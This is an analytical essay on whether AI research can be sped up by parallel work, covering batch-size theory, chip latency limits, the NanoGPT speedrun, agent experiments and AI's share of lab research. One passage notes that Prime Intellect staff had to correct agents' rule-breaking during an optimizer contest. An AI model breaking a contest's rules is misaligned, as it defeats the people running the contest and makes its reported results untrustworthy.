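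The first corrections came within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI says its own audit found the error, but Infobae credits outside experts.

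Bolan and colleagues point out that Lean checks a proof against a formal statement of the theorem, but only a human reader can tell whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. Every statement in Tao's project concerned two short equations. A formal statement of the Unique Games Conjecture rests on many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them could make a valid proof worthless.

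OpenAI checked its earlier, smaller releases more thoroughly. In May 2026 it announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, according to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People wrote up those arguments with the model's help before the model formalized them, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By October there were far too many results for people to give each one that much attention.

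Many specialists can check manuscripts at the same time, so the delay comes from a shortage of specialists and hardly at all from serial depth. If checking one manuscript took a specialist two weeks (an invented figure), one person would need about 28 years to check all 722, while 722 people could finish in two weeks. Machines can also do part of the checking quickly. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint, OpenAI's figures are about 88 hours for the model to find the solution and 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

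Understanding the results may take longer than checking them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. People can't easily build on a proof they don't understand. Other AI systems might be able to build on it, especially from a Lean file, and the shortage of human readers would then matter less.

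The release so far consists of answers to problems, and nobody quoted in these reports credits it with a new framework. Most of the problems were well known, although several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the narrower ones itself. An answer may contain a method that later becomes the basis of a field, but that depends on what other people do with it, and after a few days or weeks it is too early to tell. OpenAI says the May result has already inspired further work, which is modest evidence that others can use what its models find.

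### When nobody has stated the question

In all three cases, the questions were mostly clear and the workers could tell, at least in principle, whether an answer was right. Bolan and colleagues think a precise goal, independent tasks and a wide range of difficulty helped their project succeed. They chose the problem partly because it suited crowdsourcing. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, similarly thinks broad collaboration and AI are better suited to large sets of moderately difficult questions than to the deep problems that mathematicians traditionally work on. If OpenAI's claims about famous conjectures hold up, they would weaken his point about AI.

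A young paradigm often has no such list. Physicists in 1913 could not have given a thousand colleagues the task of finding Schrödinger's equation, because nobody yet knew about the matter waves it describes. Heisenberg's advance began when he stopped asking where the electron's orbit was. Extra researchers can explore such changes of question in parallel, but they can't divide them into a list of tasks to complete.

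Some steps toward a new paradigm resemble mathematics in having a clear question or a precise test. How to train a network's middle layers was a fairly clear question in 1958, and a small experiment could have tested any proposed answer. Physicists could test theories of the atom precisely against helium's spectrum. On steps like these, a large number of AI researchers might do as well as they do in mathematics.

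Other steps had no quick test. LeCun's digit network worked in 1989, but no experiment on the computers of the time could have shown that its successors would beat every rival on photographs. A counterexample to an algebraic law can be confirmed as soon as someone checks it, but a good new approach in science may do worse than the old one for years. A thousand teams that kept only the best-scoring methods of the time might have dropped LeCun's approach.

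Solving problems faster also uses up good ones. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that people are now mining fruitful open problems in a non-renewable way. Tao adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason not to share promising directions. If good problems ran short, progress would depend more on how quickly people or AI systems could pose new ones.

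Quick answers can also prevent people from developing a theory. Participants in the Equational Theories Project developed a sophisticated theory to understand law 854, and others later found finite counterexamples that settled the same questions without it. Bolan and colleagues write that nobody in the project would have found the theory if the counterexamples had come first.

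## A training run as a chain of dependent steps

Unlike mathematicians, AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training is a chain of dependent steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of examples through the network, computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error, and adjusts the weights slightly. The next step starts from the new weights, so it has to wait for the previous one to finish, and a large run can take millions of steps.

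However, a laboratory with more chips can reduce the number of steps, up to a point, by processing more examples in each one.

### The critical batch size

A batch is a sample of the data, so its gradient is only an estimate. In a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, so doubling the batch allows nearly twice as much progress per step. Two very large batches give almost the same gradient, so doubling a very large batch adds little. Even a perfect gradient is accurate only near the current weights, so the model cannot learn everything in one step.

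McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with a relation that one can write as two formulas:

S = S_min(1 + B_c/B)

E = E_min(1 + B/B_c)

A model trained with batches of size B needs S steps and E examples to reach a given performance. S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which would require enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require tiny ones. The critical batch size B_c is E_min/S_min.

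| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| B_c/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| B_c | 2 | 2 |
| 4B_c | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16B_c | 1.06 | 17 |

Raising the batch size from B_c to 4B_c cuts the number of training steps by three-eighths but uses 2.5 times as much compute. Raising it further to 16B_c cuts the remaining steps by only 15% and more than triples the compute.

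Since B_c = E_min/S_min, the first formula is the same as S = S_min + E_min/B. This has the form of Amdahl's law, with the batch size in place of the number of workers.

The theory also predicts B_c from the noise in the gradient. In its simplest version, B_c is roughly the sum of the variances of the gradient's components across individual examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. McCandlish and colleagues tested this estimate on eight tasks and found that it matched the largest useful batch size to within about a factor of ten. That size ranged from tens of thousands of photographs for ImageNet to millions of game observations for an agent learning to play Dota 2.

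### How it grows with data

More recent experiments on language models suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters. With the data fixed, B_c grew only as the 0.087th power of model size, so a model 14 times larger could use batches only about 26% larger. With the model fixed, B_c grew as the 0.47th power of the amount of data, which is roughly its square root. They defined B_c as the batch size that needs 20% extra data, whereas the formulas above use 100%, so only the growth rates are comparable. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found the same dependence on data with a different training method.

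With an exponent of 0.47, ten times as much data allows batches about three times as large, so the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps. Developers who follow the usual recipe increase data in proportion to the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute would use ten times the data and have a chain only about 3.4 times as long.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how B_c changes during training. They took saved copies of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at each of several batch sizes. B_c, the largest batch that did no noticeable harm, was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, for both models. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size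 twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better result with 43% fewer steps.

The older theory's estimate of B_c from gradient noise was too low by several orders of magnitude, so *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats gradient noise as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate. It is also unclear how the levelling off fits with square-root growth. If B_c really stops growing, longer runs will need more steps in direct proportion to their data.

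The critical batch size probably also depends on the training method. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, Zhang's formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which used a newer method on the same amount of data, found almost no loss of quality with batches of 2 million tokens. The two papers define the limit differently, so the comparison only hints that better methods could shorten the chain.

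### Delays between chips

Each step contains a shorter chain, because data must pass through the network's layers in order and the error signal must come back through them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated the minimum time for a step. In their simplified network, each block of layers performs two large matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. Starting each multiplication and exchanging its results takes about 9 microseconds, however many chips share the work. A step through 100 blocks therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

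Suppose a laboratory trains such a model on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. The run needs 3.75 million steps, which would take at least about three and three-quarter hours. Real runs take far longer: DeepSeek's base model took nearly two months, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume three months for the largest runs. Companies seldom publish how long their newest runs took. A few hours of a run are therefore unavoidable because each step depends on the last, and most of the remaining time goes to arithmetic that could be split among more chips.

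Nobody could get close to four hours without wasting most of the chips' time, though. The more finely a laboratory divides the work, the longer each chip spends moving data instead of calculating. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this becomes a serious problem for a three-month run above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a hundred times more than the largest run when they wrote. In their formula, the threshold rises with the square of the run's duration. A run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore finish efficiently in about nine days, using ten times as many chips as it would need over three months.

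Developers who let a run last for months are probably choosing a bigger job over a quicker one, as Gustafson's users did. If so, the minimum step time of a large experiment is partly a choice, and a laboratory could shorten it by training a smaller model or giving one run more of its chips.

This freedom shrinks as runs grow. Above about 10³¹ operations, a three-month run is impossible with today's technology at any price, because the unavoidable delays alone would take at least that long. Faster connections between chips might raise the limit a hundredfold. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers.

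Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that B_c grows as the sixth root of a run's compute. Zhang's measurements imply growth closer to the fourth root, which would allow larger runs. All these limits are theoretical, and the formula is so sensitive to its inputs that they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. At the growth rate the paper assumed, 4.2-fold a year, the largest runs would reach 10²⁸ operations in late 2027.

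### Small experiments in place of large ones

By the same square-root rule, an experiment with a thousandth of the computing could take about three days instead of three months. If ten ideas each build on the one before, testing each in its own three-month run would take two and a half years. Testing them in three-day runs and confirming the final result in one large run would take about four months. A laboratory could also try a thousand variants at the small size with the computing needed for one large run. But all of this depends on the results of small experiments holding for large models.

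*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which past inventions small experiments would have revealed. It starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An invention's gain here is how many times more computing the old method needs to reach the same result.

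They first took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older one. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains over an older LSTM network multiplied to 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Parallel teams that each improve a different component should therefore expect a smaller combined gain than their separate tests suggest.

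Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each kind improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then extended these trends to the computing that developers typically used for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
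|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger models. At the smallest scales, all the changes together, including some that Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers, give less than a 100-fold gain.

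The second change shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it with a rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, that calls for much more data. The two rules give similar results in the range Kaplan's group tested and diverge above it. Later researchers traced the error in the first rule partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments.

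Ho and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that new methods had made a negligible difference to how steeply models improve with size. They worked from published results, in which newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. Gundlach and colleagues measured the difference in steepness directly, but only in tiny models, and had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the LSTM. When they varied the measured difference by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The transformer's advantage therefore probably grows with scale, but the figure of 352 could be far off.

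Experiments on such small models can't justify treating the finding as conclusive, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does. But the paper is right that if better algorithms help only at larger scales, automated researchers could discover them and still have to wait for the chips to use them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same issue for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

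An invention of this kind might even look worse than its rival at small scale. Suppose a new method's efficiency relative to its rival grows as the cube root of the computing used (an invented exponent), so that a thousandfold increase in computing multiplies it by ten. If the method is half as efficient as its rival at 10¹⁶ operations, it will be five times as efficient at 10¹⁹ and fifty times as efficient at 10²². A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁶ would reject it. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, could miss it for the same reason.

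But researchers can train several small models of different sizes and compare how fast each method improves with size. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's steeper trend this way, with experiments that took little compute. These runs do not depend on one another, so a laboratory can do them all at once. The transformer also performed better at the smallest sizes, so even a single small test would have shown its advantage.

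Such trends can also mislead, as Kaplan's rule shows, and some methods may have no visible trend in small models. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, for instance, seems to have needed a strong base model. Small experiments can therefore remove many of the long waits from a chain, but probably not all. A laboratory also needs a large run to show that a new paradigm beats its rivals at full size. Forecasters disagree about how much a limited supply of chips for experiments would slow automated research.

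### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems in machine learning need more sequential computation, which more parallel computation cannot replace. They give the example of Sudoku, where one can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but each square of a hard puzzle depends on others.

Their definition comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources a problem needs grow with the size N of its input. They call a problem parallel if it can be solved by a circuit of logic gates whose depth grows no faster than a power of log N and whose width grows no faster than a power of N. With a million inputs, log N is about 20 in base two, so a depth of (log N)² would mean about 400 layers of gates instead of a million successive steps. Any problem without such a circuit is inherently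 serial.

Most specialists believe that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have proved a weaker result, that if even one of the problems called P-complete has a fast parallel solution, so does every problem solvable in polynomial time.

| Problem | Why it may be inherently serial |
|---|---|
| Working out the output of a circuit of logic gates | Proved P-complete |
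| Predicting Rule 110, a row of cells that changes by eight simple rules | Proved P-complete |
| Predicting the exact motion of many colliding particles | Colliding balls can imitate any computer |
| Choosing good actions in certain long decision problems | Theorem by Liu and colleagues |
| Answering mathematical questions | Conjecture, since the solutions resemble circuits of arithmetic |

A transformer that answers in a single pass has a fixed number of layers and so performs a fixed number of successive steps. If the specialists are right, it cannot solve every case of an inherently serial problem, however wide its layers are. A transformer can solve more cases by writing out its reasoning, because each new token adds a step.

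Liu and colleagues also collect experimental evidence. On four sets of mathematics problems, models that wrote one long chain of reasoning did better than models that spent the same number of tokens on several shorter attempts and took a majority vote. In a simulated walking task, a network with eight layers beat one with four layers that were each 16 times as wide. These results suggest that letting an AI researcher think for longer works better than running more copies that each think briefly.

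They do not show that research as a whole is inherently serial. The steps in the theory can be extremely short. A computation with a billion dependent steps of one microsecond each takes less than 17 minutes. Serial depth delays research for years only when the steps are slow, as large training runs and physical experiments often are.

The theory also concerns the hardest cases of a problem and mostly exact answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical cases, or give a good enough approximation. In training, for example, reproducing the exact weights of a model after a million updates might well require all million updates. But developers only want a model that works equally well, and they can reach one with different weights in fewer steps by using larger batches.

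Much of research is also a search for something hard to find but comparatively easy to check. Liu and colleagues say that their hypothesis applies less to problems too hard to solve in polynomial time, where the total amount of computing matters more than its order. Many copies can share a search of that kind. The comparison with majority voting is also weak evidence about research teams, because in voting each attempt is made without access to the others, whereas researchers can build on each other's results.

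## The NanoGPT speedrun: were the improvements found in the only possible order?

The updates within a training run have to happen in order, but improvements to the training program don't have to. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public training contest, and anyone can download and rerun the code behind every record. A run now takes less than two minutes, so researchers can test which improvements depended on earlier ones. For backpropagation or Schrödinger's equation, the only evidence of such dependence is dates and recollections.

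### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

Entrants train a model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on text outside the training data falls to 3.28. At that loss, predicting the next token is about as uncertain as choosing among 27 equally likely ones. All entrants use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs but may change nearly everything else about the training. The contest started in May 2024 from a program by Karpathy that takes 45 minutes to train a model like GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019.

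By January 2025 the record was about three minutes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. By then the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. Wang (2026) reported in June that the company Recursive had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in a project that used AI for AI research.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a separate optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of time. Entrants must keep the model and data fixed and may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into new weights) and related settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). Results vary by chance from run to run, so a record must also pass a statistical test. Most entries start from Muon, an optimizer that was invented for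 the speedrun and stops a few directions from dominating each update.

Gains from careful tuning can be mistaken for gains from a new idea. A contributor quoted on Backlist, a site that collects posts about AI, cut Muon's step count from 3,325 to 3,250 just by choosing better settings. Any new method would have appeared to save 75 more steps when compared with the untuned version than with the tuned one.

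### Separable pairs and chains

Suppose a program trains the model in 100 seconds. Improvement A alone cuts this to 95 seconds, and improvement B alone cuts it to 96. The two are separable if each gives the same proportional gain with or without the other. Together they then cut the time to 100 × 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2 seconds, and two people could have found them at the same time. If B instead helped only once A was present, the two would form a chain.

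| Relation | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 100 | 95 | 96 | 91.2 | 1.00 |
| Chain: B needs A | 100 | 95 | 100 | 91.2 | 0.96 |
| Overlap: A makes B useless | 100 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 1.04 |
| Useful only as a pair | 100 | 101 | 102 | 91.2 | 0.89 |

The ratio's numerator is the time with neither improvement multiplied by the time with both, and its denominator is the product of the times with each improvement alone. The ratio is 1 if the pair is separable, below 1 if the improvements help each other, and above 1 if they overlap.

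A separable pair and a chain would both appear in the list of records as 100, 95 and 91.2. To tell them apart, we also need the time with B only. We can get it with an ablation, which is a run with one change removed, by timing the finished program without A.

Published estimates of what each change contributed don't show whether the changes depended on one another. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that each saved roughly half a second to four seconds, 28 seconds in all. If each figure is the saving when that change was added, the figures would add up to the total even if some changes worked only because of earlier ones. The records also bundle changes together, with one submission contributing to three of the sixteen.

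No published study appears to have applied the test to the whole list of records, although the computing would be feasible. The 82 records up to April 2026 form 3,321 pairs. Removing each pair from the latest program and running the result eight times, at two minutes a run, would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, half of what Prime Intellect's agents used in two weeks. Measuring small effects would take more runs, because the ratio combines four noisy averages and needs twice as many runs as a simple comparison for the same precision.

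The programming would be harder, because later records often rewrite code that earlier ones introduced, so removing an early change can break the program. Someone would also have to retune the settings after each removal. Otherwise, an improvement could appear to depend on the removed change only because the settings no longer suited it. The result would still help set the limit on parallel research in growth models such as Trammell's.

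### What the records and ablations reveal

Even without a full study, it is clear that contributors could have found the improvements in a different order. METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the total gain. Most of them were available before anyone used them in the speedrun, and people could have tried many of them at the same time. Some could not be tried until work outside the contest was finished. Record 12, for instance, gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released tool for programming attention.

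Among the first 20 records, only Muon was an invention, but a third of the later ones were. Real chains of dependence appear among these later records. Polar Express is a more accurate way to calculate Muon's update, and another record sped up a matrix multiplication inside the same calculation. Neither had anything to improve before Muon existed. But neither needs the other, so these three improvements have a serial depth of only two.

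The optimizer track has a similar structure. NorMuon, MuonEq and Contra-Muon all modify Muon's update. NorMuon rescales it after the main calculation and MuonEq before, so they are nearly the same idea. Yet one of Prime Intellect's agents first tested MuonEq about 74 hours after NorMuon. The agent did not need NorMuon's results to run the second test, but had not considered it until then.

More direct evidence comes from agents that removed parts of their own programs. In May 2026 Prime Intellect had its agents take out one component at a time. In the most thorough round, removing harmful components and retuning some settings saved about 20 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, gives examples of the other relations in the table:

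- Overlap: the model Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalisation made them useless. Had it started with the normalisation, it could have skipped both.
- Chain: Claude Opus 5 returned to a setting it had tuned earlier and got a new record, because the rest of the program had changed.
- Useful only as a pair: when Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs that were worse separately but better together.

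A team that tests one change per person would miss pairs of this last kind, because each person would report a failure and the team would drop both changes. With 100 candidate changes, the team would have 4,950 pairs to test. It could still run these tests in parallel, but there would be about 50 times as many as when testing each change alone.

An idea that is wrongly rejected and later succeeds can seem to have needed the improvements made in between, even if it didn't. Prime Intellect found that weaker models often rejected ideas after a single run or because of errors in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful form of normalisation because of its own bugs.

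The separability test also leaves out how people come up with ideas. One leading contributor told METR that he mostly looked for anomalies in the current model's weights and then thought of an explanation to test. His improvements might work in the original program, but he might never have thought of them without a later version to examine. Ablations would count such improvements as separable, so they give only a lower limit on serial depth when used to estimate how quickly people could have found everything.

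### How much work went into the records

In July 2026 METR estimated that 82 speedrun records had taken about 1,650 hours of human effort. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, worth 9.8% in all, had taken them about 142 hours. METR had an AI model estimate the hours for each record from the code and discussion, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' figures.

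One person working full time could do that in about 41 weeks, but the contest had lasted almost 100. So even if each record had needed the one before, more than half of the delay would have come from how little time people spent on the contest. The 41-week estimate is probably low because it leaves out the work of failed entrants, the research behind borrowed ideas and much informal thinking. One contributor put his own background thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over a year. If others did as much, that work would account for most of the remaining 59 weeks.

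Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tried about 30 ideas over three days before one of them, a new form of attention, gave a 3.1% gain. The program also silently ignored one setting for months before an AI system called Station noticed. Two contributors each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas.

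The chain formula shows roughly how much separability matters here. Suppose 8,200 researchers had worked on the 82 records with λ = 0.5, and each record needed at least one hour for programming and repeated runs (a guess). If the records formed a single chain, everyone would work on one record at a time and finish in about 100 hours, of which the one-hour minimums account for 82. If all the records were separable, 100 researchers could work on each at the same time and finish in about three hours. The three-hour estimate is optimistic, because nobody could have divided up a list of ideas that did not exist yet. Both estimates are far shorter than the actual two years.

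METR also found that the cost of a 1% gain had been surprisingly steady since record 19, in January 2025. Each one took around 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before then, a 1% gain cost about $200, because contributors were mostly bringing in known methods. The two contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a much wider range.

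### Agents and the expenditure horizon

The first systematic test of AI agents on the speedrun kept the improvements in the order humans found them. Miller, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2025) made 19 tasks from successive records. In each, an agent received the previous record's program and tried to reproduce the next improvement, with or without a hint that ranged from pseudocode to a description like a research paper. The best agents, which used models that are now out of date, recovered less than half of the human speed-up, according to a summary of the work, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*.

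METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it people do. The definition makes sense only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, with 32 GPUs, and started them from record 78. An earlier attempt from record 12 had failed as a test because the models already knew some of the later records. After METR reran the results to remove lucky measurements, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and made training about 1.5% faster. The contest's maintainer judged about 60% of that gain good enough to accept and described the agents' changes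 as mostly fiddling with settings.

These horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The agents also ran experiments wastefully, and compute made up 70% to 90% of most budgets, although METR doubts that cheaper experiments would have produced much larger gains.

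An agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget would not necessarily achieve ten times the gain if it were run ten times. METR suggests that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once it has found those, further runs would add little, though people could still find the rest. More copies of the same agent would then be of little use even if all the remaining improvements were separable. The evidence fits this explanation, but METR ran each model only once at this budget and did not test many copies.

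### Agents on the optimizer track

Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave its agents far more computing power. In May 2026, it let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, work on the optimizer track for about two weeks. They made roughly 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

The agents had human help. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but also to correct rule-breaking or restart an agent. People kept publishing better methods during the experiment, and the agents' best programs built on them. Claude found Contra-Muon, an important part of its record, only because a restart had made it look at recent human entries again. In one phase Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

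In the August experiment, Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times without access to the internet or human entries. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human claim at the time, not yet accepted, was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and that claim. Opus 5 closed 54%, and GPT-5.5, one of the two models from May, closed 8%.

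So the strongest agents did not need to see the human records in order, or at all. But their successful methods all resembled ones in the literature, which they had presumably seen in training. Almost all the models found the same ideas, so a hundred runs would mostly repeat one another. The best models stood out by testing ideas more carefully and interpreting noisy results better.

The August results also allow a rough comparison between many short runs and one long one. Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after a day, probably in the best of three attempts. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart by then. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 isolated copies would have reached about 2,930 steps after a day, and the best of 10,000 about 2,870. The single run that Prime Intellect continued reached 2,726 steps in less than nine days.

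Copies that shared their results could do much better than isolated ones, because they could combine separable improvements. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs in the cloud, tested something close to this on a related task. One agent with 16 GPUs took about 8 hours to reach a loss that took 72 hours in a simulated run of one experiment at a time. That ninefold gain corresponds to a λ of about 0.79. This figure measures how well experiments can be run in parallel, not how well research can be divided among researchers, and it comes from a single test by a company that benefits from the result.

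### An easy case

The speedrun suits parallel research about as well as any problem in machine learning. Experiments take minutes, everyone agrees on the score, and all the code is public. Research on a new paradigm usually involves longer waits for results and has no agreed score, so extra researchers would probably save a smaller share of the time there.

However, work on a younger program may be easier to divide. After two years of tuning, the parts of the speedrun program fit each other so closely that a change to one can spoil the settings of the rest. Earlier, as the record fell from 45 minutes to three, people could bring in one known method after another. A new paradigm might go through a similar phase soon after its central idea appears, but only if other fields already have useful methods to borrow.

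Some of the results carry over to large models. Developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger than the speedrun's model. But a contest at 124 million parameters does little to reward changes that help more at larger scale, as the transformer does.

The contest also rules out most of the work of starting a paradigm. Entrants on the optimizer track cannot replace the transformer. Entrants on the main track can, but the replacement would have to beat a highly tuned transformer within 80 seconds of training. Prime Intellect came closest to testing invention in a phase when it accepted only new ideas, and that phase produced no improvement. The stronger models in August found no fundamentally new method either, though nobody had required them to. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or a result of the speedrun, where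 combining known methods still works well.

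## Teams of AI research agents

The agents in the speedrun tests mostly worked alone. Other experiments measured more directly what extra copies add, by putting several agents on one problem or letting one agent run many trials at once. The teams in these experiments had eight agents or fewer, whereas Anthropic alone already runs tens of thousands.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, the AI does large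 parts of a task under close human direction. These two levels together cover more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly one per agent every 80 seconds if nearly all of them came from that platform. These agents can't be counted as 30,000 researchers, since many may be fixing bugs or waiting for a test to finish. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

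All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic calculated its index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. That may change. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'.

The share of the work Claude does also differs from the speed-up it provides. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. But as with the checking of OpenAI's manuscripts, the constraint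 comes more from a shortage of reviewers than from steps that must be done in sequence.

### Eight robots instead of one

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how long different-sized teams of coding agents took to reach the same goal. Each agent used its own two-armed robot to develop a control program for a physical task. One task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target, and the other was to put pins into 4-millimetre holes. The agents shared their code and could copy or merge whatever worked for the others.

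| Task | One agent and robot | Eight agents and robots | Speed-up | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| Inserting pins | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 2.25 | At least 0.39 |

A parallel exponent of about 0.4 is low, but the chain formula also allows that the robots may have shared the search without any loss (λ = 1) while part of the work took a fixed time. For the block task, that would mean about 1.6 hours of minimum step time and 3.4 hours of search. A hundred robots would then need about 1.6 hours, compared with about 40 minutes if the low exponent is correct. Results from two team sizes are not enough to choose between these explanations.

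Both effects were probably present. A physical trial takes time on any robot, and the pin task required 50 successes in a row. Xiao and colleagues also found that agents in larger teams spent more time summarising each other's work and less time running their robots. The amount of text the agents processed grew roughly in proportion to team size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. Much of the effort also went into ideas that added little. The pin team tried more than 70, and a few accounted for most of the progress. One change to the training method raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while two later changes added about one point each.

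*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in teams of agents that build web applications. The text processed per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, then rose as coordination came to dominate. This measures computation rather than time, so it does not confirm Brooks's law's prediction that larger teams finish later.

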